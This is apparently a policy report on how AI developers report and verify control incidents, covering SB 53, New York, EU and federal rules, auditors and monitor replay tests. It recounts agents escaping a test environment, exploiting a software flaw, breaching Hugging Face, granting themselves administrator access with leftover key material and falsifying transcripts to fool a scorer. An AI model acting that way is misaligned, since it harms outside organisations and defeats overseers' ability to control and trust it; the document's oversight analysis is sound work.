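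These incidents can still be serious. On 19 July, during a separate test, another internal model found that earlier agents had left behind material for making signing keys, and used it to give itself new administrator access. Hoefer notes that the voluntary guidance US agencies published in October covers control incidents whether or not they affect anyone outside the developer. But outsiders could not discover an incident that affected only the developer, so they depend on the developer choosing to report it.

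Most of the published cases became public because an agent had touched somebody else's system, so they are likely to overstate how often outsiders can check a developer. An expert cited by Reuters suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can say how many such incidents there have been.

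Suppliers may hold a few useful records. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a software repository. If OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, that company has a dated description of it. The description would help show when OpenAI understood how its agents had escaped, but not what the agents had read.

### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

When an incident has no effects outside the company, the only witnesses are people who work there. An employee could tell a regulator that a published timeline leaves out an earlier alert, or that the company has a review it never submitted. Such a claim is most useful when it identifies a record the regulator can request. An employee's memory alone is weaker evidence, since they may have seen only part of the incident or have a grievance against the company.

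California law has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the state's AI safety law. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The protections might not cover an on-call engineer who answers security alerts or an employee who reports a smaller incident.

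A lack of whistleblower reports gives a regulator little assurance that there was no incident if only a small team would have known about one. Suppose each employee who knows about a hidden incident has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If fifty know, it is about 92%. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so the real chance could be much lower.

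An embedded evaluator from an outside organisation works inside the developer, with continuing access to its staff and records. They could read an alert the day it arrives and note what staff say about it before anyone knows how the incident will end. If one had been at OpenAI on 27 June, there might now be an outside record of why staff let the test run continue.

Outside access at Anthropic has so far focused on incidents that had already happened. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models, and by September the two had signed an agreement. Being able to run the models would be an improvement on METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI, in which they could not run the main model. But a review of past incidents depends on the company having found them, as the missing batch of transcripts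 showed.

Embedded evaluators would need the right to choose which records they examine and to publish some findings without the developer's approval. At a minimum, they could publish the number of control incidents each quarter and state whether the developer's public reviews had left out anything important. If they could not publish independently, the public would know only that an outsider had been given access. The evaluators would also need enough time and expertise to use their access, as the Davis-Besse case showed.

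## What the law requires developers to report

Embedded evaluators can enter a company only if it agrees, but a legislature can require a developer to report incidents. In March 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no significant legislative initiative on AI incident reporting in the United States, although China, the EU, Brazil and Canada had enacted or proposed mandatory schemes. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models, and parts of the EU's AI Act now apply to these models.

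### California's short notice

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train frontier models, defined as models trained with a very large amount of computing. These companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

An incident is critical if someone dies or is injured because a developer loses control of a model, or as a result of unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An incident is also critical if it causes a catastrophe, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only one kind of critical incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer need not report this deception if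 it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

The law's section on reporting, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the developer to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer does not have to give a cause, a timeline or a remedy, so the document is an incident notification rather than a post-incident review. The developer must send it within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

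A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but the section does not require it to. Microsoft kept an explanation on its website for about six months while knowing it was wrong. A developer could leave such an explanation in California's files indefinitely, and few people would be able to notice, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The Office must review what developers send, but the section gives it no power to demand logs or question staff. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), but first needs a reason to suspect a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports,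 whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a more favourable account. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, in which the state trusts companies to manage and disclose those risks and government bodies verify their claims. The law has so far provided little means of verifying incident reports. The report itself recommends that California strengthen its capacity for assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

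From 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. With so few companies and such a high threshold, there may be little to aggregate. If the Office received one report in a year, it could not say much about the incident without revealing which company was involved.

In September 2026 California added two laws on outsiders who might verify post-incident reviews. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor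 Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). Neither law requires a developer to bring in an auditor after an incident.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 was the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Those audits begin in 2028. An auditor could compare an incident report with the underlying records, but only if the developer had kept them.

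The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

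The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents they must report. A first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must also analyse the root cause, including any failure of its safeguards, and keep its documentation for at least five years. The Code covers near misses only as background, when a developer has found a pattern that seems connected with a serious incident.

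The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use these powers to examine the evidence behind a developer's report, but it does not have to do so after each incident.

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened, then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would be useful for AI agents too, since developers can destroy evidence while repairing the damage. But the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, so Article 73 has little practical effect yet.

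### What Washington has asked for

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. On 16 October 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order told agencies to use it for AI.

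The guidance covers control incidents, most of which fall below California's threshold, as well as near misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that an agent's action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, so the definition leaves out actions an agent takes when it obeys a hacker's hidden instructions.

That exclusion could cause disputes about swarms of agents. In July, some of OpenAI's agents gave hundreds of assignments to others. A developer might argue that an agent that broke into Hugging Face at another agent's request was following instructions from an adversarial source. The agencies probably had human attackers in mind, but a law that borrowed their definition should make clear whether the exclusion covers instructions from other agents.

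Much of the guidance concerns evidence. Developers should preserve the model, its earlier saved versions, the test environment and records of any actions their controls rejected. They should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, have people verify key facts, and cross-check the findings with models from outside the family under investigation. METR and Redwood could not fully follow the last recommendation because they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which the same model had taken part.

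Before restarting an agent, the developer should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's run. It should also write an after-action report and record the decision to restart and the risk it has accepted. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken control of a server. A record of that decision would now show what staff knew and which risks they had considered.

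The guidance also recommends sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' security teams. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a security company's co-founder argues that the guidance still focuses too much on developers. He notes that the layers it recommends monitoring don't include the login and access records of the systems that agents use. This omission is serious because those records are among the few that the agent itself doesn't write.

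The law requires none of the ten practices, but the National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The article also advises companies to put investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. Developers who follow both the practices and this advice may write better reviews but share them with fewer outsiders.

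The White House has used stronger language. Hoefer reports that its new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. But a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcement. A developer that stayed silent would still risk angering the government, which may matter more to some companies than a $1 million fine.

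In late September, leading AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the federal approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. The auditor's value after an incident will depend on who chooses the auditor, which records they can read and who receives their findings.

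| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Cause analysis | Authority's access to evidence | Independent check | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Not required | Through enforcement by the attorney general | Not required | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
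| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | 72 hours | Not required | Through enforcement by the attorney general | Not required | Annual report by the state |
| EU, general-purpose models | Serious harm; serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | 2–15 days; final report 60 days after resolution | Required under the Code | Documents and the model | Not required | No routine publication |
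| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious harm | 2–15 days | Provider must investigate | Documents and the system | Not required | No routine publication |
| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | None | Recommended | None | Recommended | Details where appropriate |

### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and no one has suggested damage close to $1 billion. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's threshold as high and reports that advocates of tighter regulation want it lowered to cover such hacks.

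The provision on deception is harder to judge. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, although the agents seemed to be trying to fool the test's scorer and not OpenAI's staff. The state would also have had to conclude that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the officials' reading is defensible. But a developer has to classify an incident when it may know little about what its model did. A report within 15 days of OpenAI's discovery of the breach would have been due on 4 August, and the investigators did not discover the false entries until mid-August.

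*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the gap a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined incidents more broadly. It covered those that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. The break-in would have been much more likely to qualify under that definition.

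Even if the incident had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI could have complied by reporting a few lines. This invented description would have been enough: "Between 11 and 13 July 2026, models undergoing an internal test gained unauthorised access to another company's servers." OpenAI would also have had to say why the incident was critical, but it could have left out the alert of 27 June, the number of agents and the reason they attacked. Its voluntary public report contained far more than the law would have required.

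OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. Under the Code, a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due on 25 July, five days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Whether the law obliged OpenAI to report is less clear. The AI Act generally exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. An unreleased research model ran most of the agents, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, ran the rest. A developer that used only unreleased models might therefore have a stronger argument for not reporting an equally serious attack.

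The EU does not routinely publish these reports, so outsiders cannot compare what OpenAI told the regulator with its public account. GovAI also notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

California may still obtain OpenAI's internal records through a lawsuit. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could request relevant staff messages, which no incident report under SB 53 would contain.

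### Where to set the threshold

The first two of seven recommendations in GovAI's September 2026 brief would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

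Requiring developers to report near misses could have made a large difference in this case. If a law had required OpenAI to report the agents' message board within 48 hours of the alert on 27 June, a regulator would have heard about it by 29 June, ten days before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. The regulator might not have understood the message board's importance any better than OpenAI's staff did, but it could have asked them why they let the test continue.

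OpenAI now also wants a broader law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked California to make developers monitor models in training or testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. That wording covers the attack on Hugging Face, but not the false murder tip or the visa applications, where the models only submitted forms, or the 956 secrets that agents read on OpenAI's own systems. If lawmakers used it to define reportable incidents, they would miss the ones that outsiders are least able to discover.

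A lower threshold would bring in many more useful reports, but the state would find it harder to tell whether a developer had left any out. Outsiders would usually notice an incident that killed 50 people, so they could tell if a developer had failed to report it. They would rarely know about a near miss inside a test environment.

Words such as "significant" in the federal definition also let developers decide that an event doesn't count. Lawmakers could instead list specific events, as aviation regulations do. The list could include any unauthorised internet connection, any use of credentials the operator did not provide, and any change an agent makes to its own logs. A developer could still hide such an event, but could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rule.

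The expert group that Newsom convened in September recommended in November that California expand reporting and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline would have made little difference to the public in July, because OpenAI published its first post a day after it discovered the link to Hugging Face. A broader definition of what companies must report would help more.

### Who would check the reports

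The expert group also proposed changes that could make auditors more independent. The state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning them to developers instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they will be invited back. Wijk and colleagues admitted something similar about their work at OpenAI.

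According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the auditors would have enough access to test the models and would give regulators unredacted findings. This would be a substantial improvement, at least for the regulator, because OpenAI could remove non-public details from METR and Redwood's report. The group's proposal would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model, after which the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate. That duty might not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because the attack ended before the state could have ordered a shutdown.

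Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would also rely on outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. Because the evaluators' duty concerns imminent risks, an evaluator who found that a developer had misdescribed an old incident might not have to tell the department, unless the mistake revealed a present danger.

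GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. A law would have to establish who decides which ones qualify, since a developer could otherwise avoid an investigation by giving an incident a low rating.

Some people want a permanent investigative agency, often called an NTSB for AI. It could choose its cases, demand records and publish its findings, but would not regulate the companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a related plan from Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, for an independent AI safety agency and mandatory breach reporting. If that agency also supervised developers, it would sometimes have to investigate its own failures, a conflict the NTSB avoids by being separate from the FAA.

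An investigator would also need jurisdiction over unreleased models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear power and aviation and proposes a legally mandated scheme. That scheme would cover only incidents after deployment, so it would leave out most of the July attack.

### Preserving the evidence and fixing the fault

GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours. It wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent responsible. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had made the fixes and that other companies had learned from the failures.

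Lawmakers could take their list of records from the federal guidance, but they would have to add a minimum retention period, because the guidance recommends keeping models and test environments only as needed to investigate an incident.

NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response and may revise its guide to managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These changes could give auditors a common standard to test against, even if no law requires developers to follow it.

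### Objections to new duties

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 in 2025, arguing that it would make developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". This was a reasonable objection to making companies write plans for disasters that had never happened. It has less force against incident reports, which describe actual events. AI agents have also broken into real organisations since the association made the complaint. But near misses are partly hypothetical, and reporting them still takes time even though no harm occurred.

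The time developers spend on reporting depends on how many reports they must file. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and its author estimates that the true number is over 80. If all 80 had required reports, each company would have filed about five a month on average, which is manageable for companies of their size. The total could rise quickly if developers had to search for incidents more thoroughly, or if each of the 700 agents in a single attack needed its own report. A rule that groups related actions into one incident would avoid most of this paperwork.

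Other critics object to state laws in particular. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it had some thoughtful provisions, but his main worry was that it would encourage states to lead on AI regulation instead of Congress, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic supported the law but also wanted federal standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The concern about a patchwork is fair because, from January, one cyberattack serious enough to meet every threshold could require a report to the EU within five days, New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days, each with different contents.

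SB 53 could let California enforce voluntary federal guidance against a developer that chose to follow it. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and developers can then choose to follow it instead of the state's rules. A developer that makes this choice and then breaks the federal standard also violates California law. The October guidance would probably not qualify as it stands, because it makes sharing information with NIST and the NSA optional.

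The Carnegie report warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but also that delay could leave the public exposed to serious risks. Incident reporting is one of the easier duties to justify introducing early, because it produces some of the evidence that later decisions need. A badly chosen definition of "incident" can still do lasting damage, because companies build their monitoring and records around it.

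A state that hears about AI failures only after a catastrophe cannot use the reports to prevent that catastrophe. Defenders of SB 53's current threshold can point out that the law is about catastrophes and that none has occurred. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

### The position in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. California's recommendations need legislation, and its legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December.

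Several bills in Congress would create national reporting duties. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) adds that the department would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The bill leaves the reporting thresholds to the department, which would set them in consultation with developers and other experts.

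The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the same month, combines incident reporting with independent audits. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it to expand reporting and to override only those state laws that are weaker. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would require prompt reports when developers lose control of autonomous agents or when critical safeguards fail, which would cover much of what happened in July. A bill from Representative Deborah Ross would support voluntary reports of AI flaws.

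Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and from January they will control the committees that can issue subpoenas. A committee could demand the on-call messages from 27 June without waiting for a reporting law. Members of both parties have formed an AI caucus that intends to assess the causes of incidents through its contacts in industry and government. The caucus will have no legal powers of its own, so, like the Cyber Safety Review Board, it will depend on companies choosing to answer.

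## Which claims in a mandatory report could be verified

A congressional committee with subpoena power could demand one company's records about one attack. A reporting law would cover every incident above its threshold, and part of its appeal is that outsiders could check what developers wrote. That hope depends on six steps:

1. A developer that has to write a review commits itself to definite claims.
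2. Outsiders can compare those claims with evidence.
3. They can obtain the evidence.
4. The evidence is complete and authentic.
5. They have the skill and time to examine it.
6. They can publish what they find, or make somebody act on it.

The conclusion follows only if every step holds, and a duty to write a report guarantees only the first. That step is still useful, because once a developer has filed a dated account, it can't quietly change its story, as long as the authority keeps every version. But a developer could fulfill that duty by writing "the agent briefly exceeded its intended scope", which is too vague for anyone to disprove from the logs. To make comparison possible, the law must also prescribe what a report contains, as the American nuclear rule does by requiring times, causes and the model of each failed part.

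Outsiders can obtain the evidence only if the developer must keep it and somebody has a right to demand it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on controlling AI agents, argues that outside evaluators still need enforceable rights to inspect models and testing procedures, contest findings, and get answers from the supervising authority.

To verify that records are complete and authentic, outsiders need records that neither the agent nor the developer can alter unnoticed, and some way to spot what is missing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* sampling logs at random, comparing a company's private documents with its public ones, and accounting for its computing power so that auditors can look for undisclosed work.

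Verifying claims takes skill and time, which cost money. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff focused on the most advanced AI. Without enough qualified people, a right of access can achieve as little as it did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

A checker who finds a false statement also needs the right to publish that finding, or an authority that must respond to it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

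### An invented report

Suppose a law requires a full review, and a developer files one about a coding agent that left its test environment on 3 March. The review contains one claim of each of the five kinds.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Who could get the evidence | How confident a checker could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened: the agent sent 40 requests to one outside company and contacted nobody else | More than 40 requests in that company's log, or traffic to any other address | The outside company, from its own log; an inspector, from the developer's network records | High on the 40, lower on "nobody else" |
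| Order of events: staff first learned of it at 09:40 on 4 March | An earlier alert or staff message about it | An inspector who can read alerts and messages; an employee | Moderate |
| Cause: the agent left because a missing file made its task impossible | Agents that have the file leave about as often | Anyone allowed to run the same model in the same environment | Low from the transcript alone, fairly high after many runs |
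| Decision: on 1 March staff reviewed a similar alert and decided that no change was needed | Signs that nobody reviewed it, or that the reasons were wrong at the time | An inspector who can read internal records | Very low without a rationale record, moderate with one |
| Remedy: since 6 March, agents in this environment have been unable to reach the internet | A test agent gets out | An inspector with access to the environment | High on the day of the test |

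The outside company can check whether the figure of 40 is correct in an afternoon. "Nobody else" and "first learned" are harder to confirm because they are claims that something did not happen.

An inspector can read too much into a successful test of the remedy, even though the remedy looks easy to check. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about what it examined but misleading about the company. The inspector might test this environment while the developer runs similar agents in another that still has the open route. An engineer might also change a network setting a week after the inspection.

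### Testing a stated cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. A missing file is a contextual factor. The checker can confirm from activity logs that the file was missing, and may find messages from the agent about it in the transcript. But this evidence doesn't show that the agent would have stayed within its limits if it had had the file.

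To test whether the missing file caused the agent to leave, the checker has to run the task with and without the file, in a sealed copy of the environment with a dummy version of the outside server. Suppose that 30 of 200 agents leave without the file, and only 4 of 200 leave with it. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large gap. If having the file never causes an agent to leave, about 26 of the 30 departures happened because it was missing. The report's explanation would then have roughly an 87% chance of being right about the original agent, provided that the new runs reproduced its circumstances. If 27 agents had left with the file instead of 4, the explanation would look weak.

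Reproducing the circumstances may be difficult. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends that developers record the agent's actions, its memory, the sources of its outside data and everything in the model's context. It also recommends recording how much autonomy the agent had, by design and in practice. According to the paper, manipulated text may be in the context only briefly and may not remain after the incident. If a web page had told the invented agent to leave and nobody had saved the page, the new runs would omit the real cause.

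### What a monitor would have done

OpenAI's claim about its monitor is harder to test because it is about something that did not happen. According to the technical report, the "currently deployed" system would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

Whether that is true depends on what OpenAI means by "initial relevant activity" and "breached", which the sentence doesn't define. OpenAI's table of events lists several candidates. Agents first reached the internet from the rebuilt software store at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and found working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July. They first got internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran a command there at 16:07 that day.

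An alert early on 8 July would have come more than three days before the breach, whether "breached" means obtaining data or running commands. But if the monitor had first reacted to the discovery of the credentials, it would have paged staff about 19 hours before the disclosure and 30 hours before the first command. OpenAI's statement would then be true only if "breached" means running commands.

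A checker could settle this by replaying the stored transcripts from 7 July onwards through the monitor as it stood when OpenAI published the claim, with the same instructions and alert thresholds. The monitor would process the transcripts in time order, with access only to what existed at each moment, and the checker would record when it first raised an alert serious enough to page somebody. Wijk and colleagues' estimated times for individual actions should be accurate enough for this, unless the alert falls very close to the 24-hour mark.

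The checker should also replay ordinary runs, because a monitor that paged staff about every agent would pass the first test but be useless. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would get 200 false alarms and might dismiss a real one. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate alongside its claim.

A successful replay would still be little evidence of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar behaviour. Outsiders can test that by trying to get past the monitor. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

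Staff might not have stopped the attack even if they had been paged in time. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the run continue. The company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A replay can't show whether staff would have followed that rule in July, but sending the on-call team a realistic alert in an unannounced drill and watching their response would give some indication.

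In a re-run, the checker would start the research model again on the same tasks, in a sealed environment with the monitor switched on, and count how often an alert came in time. Re-runs would show how much the result depended on luck, which a replay can't show because it covers only the attack that happened. They would also require access to the research model.

OpenAI also writes that the filters its products use to catch dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the riskiest outputs in the test. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although assessing this was outside their scope. But OpenAI had switched the filters off because the test measures hacking ability. The filters would presumably have stopped well-behaved agents too, so OpenAI could not have used them in July and still run a useful test.

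Small differences in wording can determine whether anyone can check such a claim. OpenAI reports in one place that a second model reviewing the agents' actions would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous ones, and in another that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. If OpenAI identified the runs, an outsider could test the second claim by counting, but "a multitude" is too vague for any count to refute.

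### A rationale record for an AI developer

The invented report's claim about 1 March is almost impossible to check as it stands. It would be much easier to check if the engineer on duty had written an entry like this one at the time:

> 1 March, 14:20. Alert 311: an agent scanned the package server for open ports. I read 2 of the 60 transcripts from this run. I considered stopping the run, cutting off the server, or continuing. I am continuing because the server has no route to the internet and agents cannot write to it. This decision should be reopened if another agent scans the server or any agent writes to it. I have told the security lead.

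The entry would take a few minutes to write. It would record what the engineer looked at, which alternatives they considered, which facts they relied on, what would change their mind and who else knew.

An auditor who arrived in April could test nearly all of the developer's report. Access logs would show whether the engineer had opened two of the transcripts. The network settings from 1 March would show whether the server had a route to the internet. If it did, the reason was wrong, and the auditor could ask whether the engineer should have known. If another agent scanned the server on 2 March and nobody reopened the decision, the auditor would have found a failure missing from the report.

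The engineer could still write a false reason, or ask a language model for a plausible one. The auditor should give more weight to facts that other records confirm than to how thorough the entry sounds. If the developer deposited a fingerprint of each day's entries with an outsider, the auditor could tell if anyone added a better reason after the incident.

Staff receive too many alerts to write an entry for every one. A law could require an entry whenever staff confirm that an agent has crossed a limit and then let it continue, restart it or leave the safeguards unchanged. Similarly, GAO wants the Secret Service to explain its decisions when an incident leads to no change in policy. Brundage and colleagues already include decision records and logs of escalated concerns in the evidence for their more thorough audits, along with interviews to check whether staff follow the written policy.

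At OpenAI, such an entry for 27 June would have shown what responders thought the agents could reach through the software store. It might also have helped the company when the store crashed a week later, because responders could have looked up earlier decisions about the store and learned of the message board.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers can object that the evidence would reveal how they train their models or would give attackers a working method. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but an inspector can examine unpublished evidence. In the invented report, only the claim about the cause requires access to the model, and the inspector can check it by running the model without learning how the developer built it. Network records, alerts, staff messages and a test agent are enough to check the other claims.

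Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work on a company's premises are likely to see more secrets than those who work remotely, sometimes by accident. They suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already admit outside inspectors.

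Software can also let outsiders test a model without either side revealing confidential information, but this technology is less mature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

A company could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. Under the terms Charnock and colleagues propose, the developer could remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any removal affected the conclusions. The developer's rights would be much narrower than those OpenAI had over METR and Redwood's report.

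Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, auditors should treat the refusal as a sign that the missing evidence is unfavourable (an adverse inference). Developers would then have less to gain from calling everything a trade secret.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, industrial plants hired the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher.

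The researchers then tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial. Of 473 plants, 233 joined the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes. These plants had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies checked a random sample of the auditors' work, and in the second year auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found that the auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that broke the limits. The plants also cut their pollution.

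This is strong evidence that the way auditors get work affects what they report. But the trial introduced the main changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most. It is also easier to measure emissions again than to confirm the cause of an AI incident. A second team could recount the requests in a server log but might reasonably disagree with the first team about why the agent sent them. Random assignment would achieve less if only two or three teams were qualified.

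Brundage and colleagues discuss funding AI auditors through insurers, regulators or an industry levy. They recommend more research instead of choosing a funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Changing who pays would not solve the whole problem. METR and Redwood worked without a fee but still needed OpenAI's permission. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators. *The Law of Stop* points out that the arrangement Anthropic's chief executive proposed would be voluntary and based on a contract, so a company might decline to renew it after a critical report.

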